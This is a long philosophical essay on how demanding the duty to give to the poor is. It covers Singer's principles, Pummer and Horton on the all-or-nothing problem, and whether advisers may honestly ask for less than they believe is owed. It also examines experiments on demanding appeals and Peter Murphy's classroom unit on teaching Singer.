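Case argues that calling further giving optional brings little relief if the balance of reasons still favours it, and that point applies here too. *Morality Is Still Demanding*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that if someone's moral reasoning moves her to make a small donation, she should feel just as bound by it when it favours a large one.

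In *Morality and Practical Reasons*, Portmore offers a way to resist even this version. He distinguishes what a person ought to do, which is what she has most reason to do, from what she is obligated to do, which somebody could rightly demand of her. For example, he ought to send his mother flowers on Mother's Day, but she could rightly demand only a card. What he ought to do also depends on non-moral reasons. Even if it would be morally best to give away an entire pay rise, he has good reasons to raise a family, travel and take music lessons, and these may sometimes outweigh the moral ones.

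By this argument, the woman may have enough reason to keep her choir, even if she could do more good without it. The argument doesn't do much to justify buying gadgets she hardly uses, because she has so little reason of any kind to buy them.

In *Oughts and Cans*, Lichtenberg argues that the language of duty and requirement may not suit our responsibilities to the very poor. She still holds that reducing poverty is morally imperative, and that we should look to institutions to help do this.

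### A number people can agree on

The blogger Scott Alexander has recommended 10 percent as a convention, a round and familiar number that people can coordinate on. His comments under *Morality Is Still Demanding* suggest why obligations might depend on conventions. He says that to call something obligatory is to say that we all agree to regard people who don't do it as bad. We could never keep such an agreement about giving away everything above survival level, and he couldn't stop thinking of people who give half their income as extremely good. An agreement about a tenth would be much easier to keep.

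MacAskill gives similar reasons in an interview that Berg quotes. He asks why the figure shouldn't be 9 or 11 percent, and answers that 10 is at least a round number. He adds that if people gave 1 percent, it would probably be money they were giving anyway, while 10 percent is achievable and makes a real difference.

A convention can be sensible even if its exact details are arbitrary. Nobody can show that a speed limit should be 30 miles an hour rather than 31, but there are good reasons not to set it at 90. Similarly, the need for a shared number explains why the pledge is set at 10 percent rather than 9.7, but not why it is set at 10 rather than 5 or 20, which are about as easy to remember.

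Another problem with Alexander's definition of obligation is that it implies slave owners had no obligation to free their slaves in a society where nobody blamed slave owners. Chappell, who mostly agrees with Alexander, avoids this result by connecting obligation with deserved blame. He sees no reason to think that everyone who falls short of perfection deserves blame, and remarks that one might as well say that everyone who falls short of the greatest possible evil deserves praise. The original poster replies that the best amounts of praise and blame are an empirical matter, whereas the post was about which actions our moral reasoning supports. This seems right, because a person may have an excellent reason to give more than 10 percent even if people agree never to blame anyone for keeping the other 90.

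### Kagan's challenge

Shelly Kagan's *The Limits of Morality* (1989) challenges anyone who thinks we must sometimes help strangers but need not always do as much good as possible. Such a moderate must explain both why we may refuse some sacrifices and why we may not refuse others.

These explanations tend to undermine each other. If the child's need makes it wrong to walk past the pond, the need is just as great when the rescuer would lose an arm, or when the woman is deciding about her next $1,000. If she may keep the $1,000 because it belongs to her, a passer-by should be able to refuse to ruin his clothes because they belong to him.

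A scalar consequentialist says that no refusal is wrong, so he cannot answer the second question. Someone who appeals to convention answers both questions by citing what we have agreed to, but doesn't explain why we should agree to it. Cullity comes closest because he uses one idea to answer both. The goods in a person's life explain why others must help her and why she may pursue those goods herself.

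Muñoz and Pummer, in *Supererogation and Conditional Obligation*, rely on a distinction between reasons that require us to act and reasons that only justify not acting. The child's need is a reason of the first kind. The loss of an arm is a reason of the second kind, because it would justify me in refusing to help, but I would do nothing wrong by giving up the arm anyway. The need can therefore be equally great in two cases but create a duty in only one. Muñoz, in *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, similarly argues that more than one dimension determines whether an act is right. The distinction makes the moderate's position coherent, but it doesn't determine how much justification the loss of $1,000 provides.

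### A guide dog or a house

Brian Berkey asks whether someone with no duty to give can still have a duty to give effectively if she does give. He compares a $40,000 gift to guide-dog training with the same sum spent on a house. At GiveWell's estimated cost per life saved, the money could have saved between 7 and 11 lives in either case. Singer has often used guide dogs as an example of ineffective giving, but effective altruists complain much less about people who buy bigger houses.

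If the gift is wrong because the money could have saved lives, spending it on the house seems at least as bad, since that leaves the same people to die and doesn't help anyone who is blind.

One response is that both are wrong, as Singer's strong principle implies. Another is that neither is wrong, which fits MacAskill's definition of effective altruism as a project that people may take up or leave. But Berg, following Berkey, objects that nobody can criticise others merely for failing to share an optional project. Chappell would answer that the gift can be a mistake without being wrong. Many effective altruists do not regard the project as optional, however. In a 2017 survey, over 56 percent saw it more as a duty than as an opportunity.

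The remaining possibility is that the gift is wrong and the house is not. This sounds perverse, but Pummer and Joe Horton have each argued that such cases exist. (This is not the Horton who revised Murphy's principle of fair shares.)

### All or nothing

Horton described the puzzle behind this view in 2017 and called it the all or nothing problem. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, sets it out with a case in which two children are about to die. You can do nothing, save one of them by sacrificing your arms, or save both by making the same sacrifice. It seems that:

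1. You may do nothing, because losing your arms is such a large sacrifice.
2. It would be wrong to save only one child, because saving both would cost you no more.
3. So if you are not going to save both, you ought to save neither.

The first two claims are plausible, and the third is absurd. (In an older version that Parfit (1996) discusses, you can save one of a stranger's arms or, at the same cost to yourself, both.)

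Gifts to charity can have the same structure. Suppose the person with $40,000 has no duty to give it away, but it would be wrong to give it to a guide dog charity when a malaria charity would do far more good at no extra cost to her. Then, if she isn't going to give it to the malaria charity, it seems she ought to buy the house rather than give to the guide dog charity.

Horton avoids this by rejecting the first claim for anyone willing to make the sacrifice. If you would give up your arms to save one child, you can't offer the loss of your arms as an excuse for not saving both. You therefore have a duty to save both, and if you won't, you should do the next best thing and save one.

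Pummer finds two difficulties with this solution. If being willing to make a sacrifice is enough to make it a duty, then nobody who makes a sacrifice for others does more than her duty. The solution also seems to require less of people who care less. Someone who was willing to give up his arms but kept them because he loved them would have acted wrongly, while someone who was never willing to give them up would have done nothing wrong.

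Pummer accepts the first two claims but denies that the third follows from them. To reach the third, Horton needs a rule that if you have decided against one permissible option, and are left with another permissible option and a wrong one, you ought to choose the permissible one. The rule works well in some cases. For example, if you aren't going to say something nice, you ought to say nothing rather than something nasty.

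But it fails in others. Pummer imagines a button that will save a hundred children but drop you into a pit of red-hot coals to die in agony. A second button will do the same and also prevent another child from losing a foot. You may refuse to press either. Pressing the first would be wrong, because you would let a child lose a foot for no reason. But if someone isn't going to press the second button, it would be ridiculous to tell her that she must therefore let the hundred children die.

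His alternative is that an act can be wrong and still be permissible if you are not going to do the best thing. You should save both children or neither, but if you aren't going to save both, you may save one or neither. On this view, the person who gives $40,000 to guide dogs may have done something wrong, but nobody should tell her she ought to have bought a house instead.

This removes the absurd advice, though the gift is still wrong and buying the house is not. Pummer can explain the difference. An act is wrong here because the person has no good excuse for not doing better. The house buyer has an excuse, because doing better would cost him $40,000. The donor lacks that excuse, because he gives up the $40,000 either way.

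*Something Is Okay!*, a paper in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, rejects the second claim instead and argues that we may do some of what would help people without doing all of it. That is easier to believe about charities than about the two children. If someone gave up her arms to save one child and then left the second to die for no reason, most people would think she had done something terrible to the second child, however much they admired the rescue.

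### When the donor prefers guide dogs

Pummer's solution applies to Berkey's case only if the better gift would require no greater sacrifice from the donor than the worse one. But people who give to guide-dog charities often have a reason for choosing them, such as a blind parent. For such a donor, switching to malaria prevention would mean giving up the chance to support a cause she loves, and Pummer then allows her to choose the guide-dog charity. According to Berg, critics including Berkey argue that this excuses much of the giving that effective altruists want to criticise.

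Pummer could reply with a stronger principle he has also proposed, that other things being equal, it is wrong to do something much worse when the better act would require only slightly more sacrifice. Many gifts to guide-dog charities would then be wrong, even from people who are fond of the dogs. But the principle also applies to personal spending. If the woman on $40,000 spends her next $1,000 on gadgets she would hardly miss, she too does something much worse to avoid a slight sacrifice. Berkey points out that this brings back an unconditional duty to give. That duty is step 1 of the repetition argument, so Pummer again needs a reason why it stops. He finds one in the permissions based on sacrifice and autonomy, but those concern how much people owe, which the conditional duty was supposed to leave open.

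*The Rules of Rescue* also allows some donors to choose a less effective charity if they give enough to make up the difference. If the woman owed $4,000 to the best charity she could find, she could instead give $8,000 to one she loved that was half as effective. Berg observes that few charities could qualify. If the charity were only a tenth as effective, she would have to give it $40,000, her entire income.

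Berg thinks effective altruists are strict about where people give but relaxed about how much, and that they should resolve this tension by asking people to give more. A moderate can partly defend the difference, because switching to a better charity is usually a much smaller sacrifice for a donor than doubling her gift. But Berg replies that giving even a small sum to a cause one feels no connection with can be alienating. And for the woman on $40,000, giving another $2,000 instead of spending it on takeaways and gadgets would also be a very small sacrifice.

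## Should a philosopher argue for a weaker conclusion than the argument supports?

Suppose two lecturers advise the woman on $40,000 to give a tenth. Anna has come to doubt the strong principle and thinks the woman owes roughly $4,000. Ben accepts the strong principle and thinks she owes about $25,000, but he expects that asking for so much would put her off. Anna needs grounds for rejecting, or at least doubting, the larger demand. Ben needs evidence about how people respond to requests, and he must also justify asking for less than he believes she owes.

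### Believing less

Nobody can consistently accept every premise of a valid argument but not its conclusion. Anna therefore has to reject or weaken a premise, for example by replacing the strong principle with the moderate one.

A philosopher who doubts her premises has a reason to argue for a weaker conclusion. Suppose she is 99 percent sure that starvation is very bad, 90 percent sure that donations prevent it, and 50 percent sure of Singer's strong principle. If these are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 45 percent. If she uses his moderate principle instead and is 80 percent sure of it, the chance is about 71 percent. These numbers are invented, but the strong principle implies the moderate one, so she can't reasonably be more confident of the strong one. She may believe the weaker conclusion and suspend judgement about the stronger.

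But a 45 percent chance that the woman owes $25,000 doesn't make it likely that she owes 45 percent of $25,000. That chance may even be a reason to give more than a tenth, since she has nearly an even chance of doing something seriously wrong if she gives only a tenth.

Anna might also appeal to what most people think. Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian whom Singer follows on many points, held that a philosopher's premises are "tested by the acceptability of his conclusions". Anthony Skelton, in *Utilitarian Practical Ethics*, contrasts this with Singer's early view that we can't infer what we ought to do from what most people think we ought to do. Singer's view seems too strong, because his drowning child example relies on a judgement that nearly everyone shares, so he needs a way to tell which common judgements to trust.

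Singer uses evolution to argue that people who favour themselves have the burden of proof. In Joseph Walker's 2023 interview *Peter Singer — Moral Truths and Moral Secrets*, he describes a story that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt told to students. An adult brother and sister have sex once, using contraception, and nothing bad comes of it. Most of the students thought this was wrong but couldn't say why. A plausible explanation is that evolution gave people an aversion to incest because incest used to produce unhealthy children. Singer thinks evolution could also explain why we give our own interests special weight. It is less likely to explain the thought that a stranger's suffering matters as much as our own, since helping strangers at our own expense does little for our descendants.

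Walker objects that impartial concern may have spread because it helps people cooperate on a global scale. Singer replies that selection works only when some variants die out, and there has been only one humanity. His reply is weaker against the idea that societies with more impartial values did better than their neighbours. Either way, the evolutionary argument gives Anna most reason to distrust her judgements about her own money, and less reason to distrust her view that strangers in other countries may keep their retirement savings.

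### What rival theories agree on

Anna may not know which moral theory is right, but she can still notice that several theories agree that affluent people should give much more than they do. In *The Life You Can Save*, Singer writes that he, Richard Miller, Brad Hooker and Garrett Cullity all accept at least moderately demanding duties to help the poor. He thinks this agreement matters more than their differences, given how little most affluent people give.

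The agreement is good evidence for the weaker claim, but because Singer accepts both claims, it isn't evidence against the stronger one. It also doesn't favour any particular percentage, and it doesn't include philosophers such as Ryan Davis, who deny that we have any general duty to aid strangers.

Skelton uses this appeal to agreement to argue that Singer is less radical than he seems, and compares him with Sidgwick. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick wrote that when an unforeseeable calamity leaves someone in pain or serious discomfort, we must help unless helping would cause a greater loss of happiness. This is at least as demanding as the strong principle, though it covers fewer cases. But in his later essays on practical ethics, Sidgwick looked for "middle axioms", rules that thoughtful people accept whatever theory they start from. He thought arguing from a disputed theory would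 lead to sectarian quarrels. In those essays he let the rich keep what they needed for their health and work, and what they spent on advancing knowledge and beauty.

Singer has also asked for much less in public than the strong principle requires, and his figures have varied a good deal. Skelton lists four. Ignoring inflation, this is what each would mean for the woman on $40,000:

| Where Singer proposed it | Standard | Her gift |
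|---|---|---|
| *Practical Ethics* | 10 percent | $4,000 |
| "The Singer Solution" (1999) | Everything above $30,000 | $10,000 |
| *One World* (2002) | At least 1 percent | $400 |
| *The Life You Can Save* (2009) | 5 percent | $2,000 |

Skelton suspects that Singer wants these figures both to raise as much money as possible and to be acceptable to people with other moral views for their own reasons. He admits that the evidence is inconclusive.

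Skelton seems right about what Singer asks for, but Singer's beliefs appear to have changed much less. He told Walker that the very wealthy should give more than they would under even his sliding scale, and he called the scale a step towards what people should really be doing. In this he resembles Ben more than Anna. Sidgwick's method also helps Ben more, because a compromise can be fair to propose even if nobody thinks it is the whole truth.

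### Asking for less

Ben wants to choose a public standard, the level of giving that someone publicly asks people to meet. As with the choice between a 5 and a 10 percent pledge, a lower standard raises more money if enough additional people meet it. Suppose 1,000 people who each earn $40,000 would give 10 percent if asked, but only 300 of them would give 25 percent. The lower standard would raise $4 million and the higher one $3 million.

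Ord points out that choosing the lower standard for this reason is "perfectly compatible" with a deep obligation to give more. Ben can therefore ask for a tenth without contradicting himself.

In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), a defence of what philosophers call esoteric morality, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer add that a very demanding standard might make people cynical about morality altogether. If living ethically takes that much, people may decide to forget about ethics and have fun.

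The idea comes from Sidgwick. Breaking a useful moral rule might sometimes do good, but if other people found out, they might lose respect for the rule, and that harm could outweigh the good. So for a consequentialist, some acts are right only if they stay secret.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept this even in the notorious case of a surgeon who could kill a patient during a delicate brain operation, without ever being suspected, and use the organs to save four others. They hold that killing the patient would be right, but only because she can expect perfect secrecy, and that nobody should recommend it. They also defend giving different moral instructions to different people, and say that consequentialists may need to discourage others from becoming consequentialists.

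Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism". He was thinking of colonial officials who taught simple rules to the people they governed and felt free to break those rules themselves. De Lazari-Radek and Singer agree that the officials' belief in their own superiority was objectionable, but deny that esoteric morality depends on it. That answers the charge of racism, but any group that decides what others should know about morality may still overestimate its own wisdom, and people who don't know what it is withholding will find it hard to correct.

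Walker asked Singer whether the 10 percent standard is an example of esoteric morality. Singer said it is, if it raises more money than a higher standard would. If someone asked him why they shouldn't give 20 or 40 percent, he would tell them that they should. He also said he was relying on Walker not to open the programme with this part of the conversation.

Unlike the surgeon's killing, though, the 10% standard doesn't seem to depend on secrecy. On de Lazari-Radek and Singer's account, killing the patient stops being right if people are likely to find out. Asking for a tenth can still raise money when everyone knows that Singer thinks we owe more. He has said so in print since 1972, and people still take the pledge. Ben can say that he is asking for a tenth but believes we owe more.

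### Honesty and publicity

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks Singer has been less open than that. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, written after the two debated, Caplan reports that Singer asked for roughly 10 percent and never explained why he had dropped his earlier demand. After reading the 2010 paper, Caplan concluded that Singer was almost certainly "feigning moderation for the greater good". In *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, he says the interview with Walker confirmed this.

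One of Caplan's readers replied that Singer had stopped emphasising obligation but hadn't changed his mind. Singer himself told Walker that he hadn't endorsed the 10 percent guideline for at least several years, which is hard to reconcile with Caplan's account of the debate.

Whether Ben deceives anyone depends on what he says. If he says "please give a tenth", he makes a request, which can't be false. If he says, as Singer did in 1993, that we do wrong by giving less than a tenth, he says something he believes. He would be lying if he said that a tenth is all anyone owes. His silence is harder to judge. The woman may plan the next thirty years on the assumption that she is meeting all her moral obligations. If Ben knows this and lets her go on believing it, she could reasonably feel manipulated when she finds out.

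A deeper objection concerns consequentialism itself. Kant, John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon all thought, in different ways, that moral principles must be ones people could openly share. *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality* (Cholbi 2020) defines an esoteric theory as one whose truth would give some people sufficient reason not to believe it or use it in their decisions. Under such a theory, what those people morally ought to believe differs from what the evidence supports.

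Brad Hooker's *Publicity in morality*, a reply to the 2010 paper, explains why this follows from the usual form of consequentialism. Recommending and blaming are acts, so the theory judges them by their consequences too. An act can therefore be right even if recommending it to anyone, publicly or privately, would be wrong. Hooker notes that de Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that there are strong consequentialist reasons to be open in most circumstances.

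Someone who thinks morality must be public will count this against consequentialism. But the objection has little force against Ben if he says openly that he thinks people owe more, because then he keeps no principle secret.

Secrecy can also fail to produce the good results meant to justify it. Walker mentions American health officials who said early in the pandemic that masks didn't work, possibly to save supplies for hospitals, and so damaged public trust. He asked Singer for a noble lie that had succeeded, and Singer couldn't think of one offhand, though Walker says the successful ones may have stayed hidden. Still, an adviser who misleads donors about what they owe risks losing their trust in everything else he tells them, including which charities work.

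### Do smaller requests raise more money?

Grodeck and Schoenegger (2022), in *Demanding the Morally Demanding*, tested whether demanding language puts people off. They gave 2,500 online participants up to £1 in earnings and let them donate any part of it to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to very poor people. A control group read about British parliamentary procedure. The other four groups read a short moral argument about global poverty. For three of these groups, the argument ended with an extra sentence saying either that they could do a lot of good by giving, that they should give, or that they were "morally obligated" to give. A second experiment, with 1,200 people, used only the control text, the argument alone, and the argument with the claim of obligation. It presented the argument on Giving What We Can's website.

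The argument raised the share of people who donated by 11 percentage points in the first experiment and 12 in the second, and the total amount donated by 52 and 43 percent. Telling people that they were obligated to give had no detectable effect on how many gave, and the results suggest that any such effect was smaller than about 10 percent in the first experiment and 7.5 percent in the second. There was weak evidence in the first experiment that donors gave less if they had read about an obligation, but this did not recur in the second.

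This is some evidence that people don't react badly to the language of duty, at least when they can lose only a pound. We can learn little from it about the strong principle, because the sentence about obligation mentioned giving "at a minimal cost to yourself" and nobody asked the participants to give a quarter of their income.

Grodeck and Schoenegger also collected data on the size of a request, but left it out of the paper. They described Giving What We Can's pledge to some participants as 1 percent of income and to others as 10 percent. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated their likelihood of ever taking the pledge at 2.47 on average for 1 percent and 2.0 for 10 percent. In the 1 percent group, 34 of 601 people clicked a link to learn more, compared with 21 of 593 in the 10 percent group.

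The 1 percent pledge drew more clicks than the 10 percent pledge, but not nearly enough to suggest that it would raise more money. If everyone who clicked had taken the pledge and kept it, and incomes were similar, the 1 percent pledge would have raised about 0.06 percent of its group's total income, and the 10 percent pledge about 0.35 percent, or about six times as much. Most people who click a link never pledge, and the difference in clicks could be due to chance. Still, to raise more money, the 1 percent pledge would need more than ten times as many people to take it and keep it equally reliably, and nothing in these results suggests that they would.

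Ben needs a comparison between 10 percent and something much higher, which neither experiment made. Nor did either experiment follow people beyond a single decision or measure whether a large demand makes them cynical. Shang and Croson's research on public radio suggests that an ambitious figure can sometimes help. Singer's prediction that asking for everything would raise less than asking for a tenth is plausible but still mostly a guess.

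### Timidity, complacency and delay

Even if asking for a tenth raises the most money this year, it might do harm over a longer period. People who give a tenth may think that is all they owe and stop considering whether to give more. Whitfield's finding that people who keep up the pledge give more over time is mild evidence against this, although their incomes probably rise too. A modest standard could also keep larger gifts looking absurd. If Singer is right that customs shape what people find possible, a demand that almost nobody meets could still make giving 20 percent seem more normal.

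Opponents of moderation often cite the abolition of slavery. Walker suggests it as an example of people making radical sacrifices in quite a short time, and asks why Singer doesn't press his full demand about poverty in the same way. Singer answers that freeing the slaves was a definite demand that would end the evil, while reducing slavery would have left the problem essentially in place. Giving has no such natural stopping point, and there is no important difference between giving 11 percent and 12 percent. He adds that slavery never had universal support, so abolition always had a good chance of success.

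The British campaign against slavery offers some support for both limited and bold demands. Campaigners first attacked the slave trade and left slavery itself for later, and Parliament banned the trade in 1807. In 1823 leading abolitionists founded a society that asked only for gradual abolition. Elizabeth Heyrick attacked this approach in an 1824 pamphlet, *Immediate, Not Gradual Abolition*. The society dropped the word "gradual" from its name in 1830, and Parliament passed an abolition act in 1833. The bolder demand may well have helped, but a large slave revolt in Jamaica and the reform of Parliament came in the same few years, so it is hard to say how much.

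Asking for a tenth differs from advising delay in that the money starts helping people immediately. But Ben thinks the woman could save several more people a year. If his caution is mistaken, those people will die, while the donors he is trying not to offend will lose nothing.

### Eating less meat

Singer has been much less moderate about meat, calling for a boycott in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Walker asks why he didn't encourage people to eat only fish, if he is willing to ask for less than he believes in about poverty. Singer answers that he and his wife found it easy to give up meat, apart from having to explain themselves to friends. He thinks giving up meat is not much more demanding than giving away 10 percent of a comfortable income.

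Anna's position is harder to defend here. The best argument for letting the woman keep most of her salary was that it belongs to her and she has some authority over it. But someone who buys factory-farmed chicken pays for a system that makes animals suffer, which seems closer to doing harm than to failing to help. If buying it is wrong, someone who cuts back by half is still doing something wrong, though half as often.

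Anna could instead question a premise. She might doubt that chickens suffer very much, or that one shopper's choices affect how many of them farmers raise. Voiron and Puumala (2025) discuss the second doubt in connection with climate change in *Climate Esoteric Morality and the Problem of Inconsequentialism*. A person's emissions don't seem wrong under consequentialism if they make no difference to the harm, and they consider whether esoteric morality could help with this problem. Esoteric morality could then support a public standard that is stricter than the theory requires, whereas Singer uses it to support a more lenient one.

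Ben makes much the same argument about meat as about money. Suppose that 2 people in 100 would give up meat if asked to, while 10 in 100 would halve the amount they eat. Asking people to halve their meat-eating would then reduce it by as much as five people giving up meat, rather than two.

But a request to eat less meat can backfire. A cow provides about as much meat as a hundred or more chickens, so a person who cuts down on beef and eats a little more chicken may cause more animals to suffer. Singer makes a similar point about fish, which are mostly small, so people eat more of them. A careful moderate would ask people to give up chicken and fish first, although beef does more damage to the climate. A small donation to a good charity carries no comparable risk, since it does some good even if a larger one would do more.

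The record since 1975 doesn't show which request works better. By Singer's account, far more animals lived miserable lives in factory farms in 2023 than when his book came out, largely because people in China had become richer and ate more meat. The animal movement has had almost no influence there, but in Europe and some other places campaigners won bans on some of the worst forms of confinement. Nobody knows what a campaign for eating less meat would have achieved instead.

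### Insects and artificial minds

Philosophers who write about other species may also stop short of where their arguments lead. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) make this criticism of three recent books: *The Edge of Sentience* by Jonathan Birch, *The Moral Circle* by Jeff Sebo and *Animals, Robots, Gods* by Webb Keane. The three authors argue that many animals and artificial systems deserve, or might deserve, far more moral consideration than they get, but then recommend fairly modest changes.

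The conclusions could be radical. Suppose we owe a being concern in proportion to its capacity for experiences such as pleasure and pain, and that an insect has a millionth of a human's capacity. There are about 10^19 insects, so together they would count as much as 10^13 people, more than a thousand times the human population. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong make a parallel argument about AI. Many philosophers think that any being that can deliberate consciously at a human level deserves at least equal rights, and it is not unreasonable to predict that AI systems will soon have this ability.

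Birch starts from the duty not to cause gratuitous suffering, which he thinks every reasonable moral view accepts. He extends it to any being with a realistic chance of being sentient, but asks only for "proportionate" precautions and would let panels of citizens decide what is proportionate. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that panels of humans will protect human interests. If each species had seats according to its numbers, its likely degree of sentience and the probability that it is sentient at all, insects might have a hundred seats for every human one. This is a weakness of relying on agreement, because people can agree on a principle while leaving all the difficult questions to whoever applies it.

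Sebo goes further in theory. In an earlier article, he accepted that a population of ants would be better than a population of humans if the ants had more pleasure in total. But in his book he recommends only that humans give themselves somewhat less priority and look for policies that benefit both humans and animals. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong write that, if his principles are right, this is like advising a murderous slave owner to beat and lynch his slaves slightly less often. They concede that such advice might sometimes work best, but call it "less than completely frank".

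Sebo has a partial defence. So many insects die young that their lives may contain more suffering than pleasure, and humans may have to survive for a long time before they can improve those lives. If so, his mild advice follows from his radical principles and these facts, and he isn't weakening his conclusion. The criticism is also less convincing against Keane, an anthropologist who mostly describes how different cultures treat animals, gods and machines. He offers few general principles that would lead to a radical conclusion.

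Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong disagree about what to conclude. One is tempted to accept that humans deserve less priority than they get, and the other would rather revise any principle that implies this. They concede that the best arguments may all support moderation. A 2025 draft of *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* on Schwitzgebel's blog suggested that the three authors' concessions might be "unwarranted timidity", while the published essay says only that they might be unwarranted.

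Birch holds himself to a similar standard in later work. In *How to Live Nonviolently in a Large Sentient World* (2026), a reply to other critics, he argues that people who dismiss radical proposals as "impractical" are assuming that some reasons outweigh the duty to reduce harm, and that they should state those reasons. He explains why he would not give individual insects robust rights. One insect hardly threatens anyone's health or food, so such a right would forbid killing it even when a swarm could ruin a harvest. He instead explores a framework based on Gandhi's ideal of nonviolence, and admits that it condemns much of modern industrial life. He calls this conclusion a "bitter pill" and says he would like it to be false.

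By the same standard, Anna can't defend stopping at a tenth by saying that a larger gift would be unrealistic. She has to name something that matters enough to outweigh the good that giving more would do. The choir and the retirement savings might qualify, but the $2,000 she spends on things she would hardly miss almost certainly does not.

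## How is the moderated argument taught, and what does teaching it change?

Anna and Ben were advising someone who wanted to know how much to give. Students assigned Singer for a course usually haven't asked for such advice, but their teacher still has to decide which version of his argument to present. The decision affects many people, since philosophy teachers often assign "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" to beginners and more than 35 anthologies had reprinted it by 2014.

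Few of those teachers have published their reasons for choosing one version over another. Peter Murphy (2014), in *So How Much Should I Give?*, observed that neither of two leading publications on teaching philosophy had ever carried a paper about teaching Singer's work on poverty. His own paper describes a two-week unit in enough detail for another teacher to run it. (He is not the Liam Murphy who defended fair shares.)

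### Starting from a tenth

Peter Murphy has used the unit at the University of Indianapolis, in an introduction to philosophy and in a first-year seminar on poverty. Before it starts, his students study Singer's pond example and his replies to objections. Murphy then separates the question of whether affluent people must share anything with the very poor from the question of how much. He counts people as affluent if they can meet their basic needs and still have money for luxuries.

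Nearly all his students think the answer to the first question is obviously yes, but they are much less sure about the second. A student who answers no to the first still has to say how much people would owe if they owed anything. If every answer she can think of is absurdly demanding, she may have the beginning of an argument against Singer. In a footnote, Murphy suggests that teachers may need to separate a third question, about what public statement would lead people to give the most. Students easily confuse this question, which is Ben's, with the second.

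Murphy opens the discussion of how much to give with the claim that every affluent person must give 10 percent of her income. He expects students to find several faults: the claim includes no reason for choosing a tenth, a flat rate may be too demanding for people with less, and someone with a fortune but no income would owe nothing. (Aloyo later raised the last two objections against MacAskill, Mogensen and Ord.) Murphy wants students to move past this familiar answer and to ask the same questions about the principles that follow.

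He then takes the class through five principles. The last column applies each one to the woman on $40,000.

| Peter Murphy's principle | What an affluent person must give | A difficulty for students to discuss | Her gift per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncomparable significance (Singer's moderate principle) | Anything that is not morally significant | A collector who truly lives for his BMWs could keep them all | About $6,000, or up to $11,000 |
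| Comparable significance (Singer's strong principle) | Everything, until the next gift would make her absolutely poor | A student would have to give away her tuition fees, and would earn and give less afterwards | $25,000 or more |
| Maximum long run | Whatever lifts the most people out of poverty over her lifetime | She could buy her child a present only if doing so helped her to earn and give more | No fixed number |
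| Same absolute amount | An equal share of the cost of ending poverty | If nine of ten bystanders ignore ten drowning children, the tenth bystander need save only one | $114 |
| Proportional means | That share, adjusted for how rich she is | The richest person in the world would owe $228 | At most $228 |

Murphy gets $114 by dividing the cost of supporting about 1.4 billion people who live on less than $1.25 a day among the 5.7 billion who live on more. Each of the 5.7 billion would support about a quarter of one person, at 31 cents a day. The equal share calculated earlier was $888, mainly because it assumed that only a billion people could pay. Murphy's students can work out that, on his count, someone living on $1.30 a day would owe 31 cents and become absolutely poor herself.

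The fifth principle multiplies $114 by a number that rises with a person's rank among the affluent. Someone in the middle owes $114, someone a quarter of the way up owes half, or $57 (Murphy's figure of $71 is a mistake), and someone at the top owes double. The multipliers average one, so the total raised stays the same. Students can see at once that even a billionaire would owe only $228, and Murphy invites them to design a better scale.

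The long-run principle leads to a different argument, about a schoolteacher who could have become a highly paid executive. Under the principle, she might owe the most that a teacher can give, or the much larger sum she could have given as an executive. Murphy leaves students to decide whether the second answer counts against the principle.

None of the five principles sets the contribution of the woman on $40,000 at a tenth of her income, and the amounts range from $114 to most of it. This comparison is a good way to show students that "give something reasonable" is too vague to be a view. Murphy doesn't tell students which principle is right.

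### The brother's shoes and the lifejacket

One of Murphy's cases tests what the moderate principle lets people keep. A man on his way to the first day of a new job is wearing shoes that belonged to his brother, who recently died in a house fire. The shoes are all he has left of his brother. He sees a child drowning in a pond and has no time to take them off, so going in will ruin them. Almost all of Murphy's students say he must go in anyway.

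Murphy raises this as a possible objection to the moderate principle and concludes that the principle survives. He assumes that the shoes have great personal significance for the man but no *moral* significance, so the principle also requires the rescue. His conclusion depends on that assumption. Akova defines a thing as morally significant to someone if losing it would considerably reduce her welfare, and a man might grieve over those shoes for years. On that definition, the moderate principle would not require the rescue, and the students' verdict would count against it. The students seem to be comparing the shoes with a life, as the strong principle requires.

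The case is awkward for anyone who thinks giving a tenth of their income is enough. If the man must give up the last trace of his brother to save one child, it is hard to see why the woman may keep gadgets she hardly uses.

Murphy uses the other case to answer students who say that people may keep some money in case they fall ill or lose their jobs. You are on a ship with a single lifejacket. Another ship has capsized nearby, and a man in the water will drown unless you throw him the jacket. If you throw it and your own ship then capsizes, you will drown.

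Students notice that the odds matter. It seems permissible to keep the jacket if your ship will very probably capsize, but much less so if it very probably won't. If the chance of capsizing is 1 percent, giving up the jacket means accepting a 1 percent risk of death to save someone from certain death. The strong principle would presumably require this, but the moderate principle might not, because many people would call a 1 percent risk of dying significant.

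Murphy then asks which ship is more like life in a rich country without savings. The woman saves about $7,000 a year, which could save one or two lives at GiveWell's estimated cost per life. If the disaster she fears is living on $3 a day, her ship is fairly safe, because that is unlikely ever to happen to her. But she is mostly saving to avoid an old age in a rented room without dental care, which is less bad than drowning but much more likely. She would also have to give up her savings every year, while the passenger gives up his jacket once. The case shows that wanting insurance doesn't excuse every refusal to help, but it doesn't settle how large a pension she may keep.

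### Reasons for teaching the weaker principle

Chappell and Meissner come closest to directly explaining the choice of the moderate principle. Their study guide, part of an online textbook on utilitarianism, uses it to set out Singer's argument, and a footnote explains that it is enough for practical purposes and harder to reject than the strong principle. They say the strong principle is plausible too, and at the end they ask students whether it is correct.

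The second reason matters most in a classroom. A student who meets only the strong principle may decide that it asks too much and think she has answered Singer. Unless someone shows her the moderate principle, she may not notice that her objection doesn't defeat it. If she starts from the moderate principle, she can reject the argument only by denying something harder to deny, such as that some of the things she buys are unimportant.

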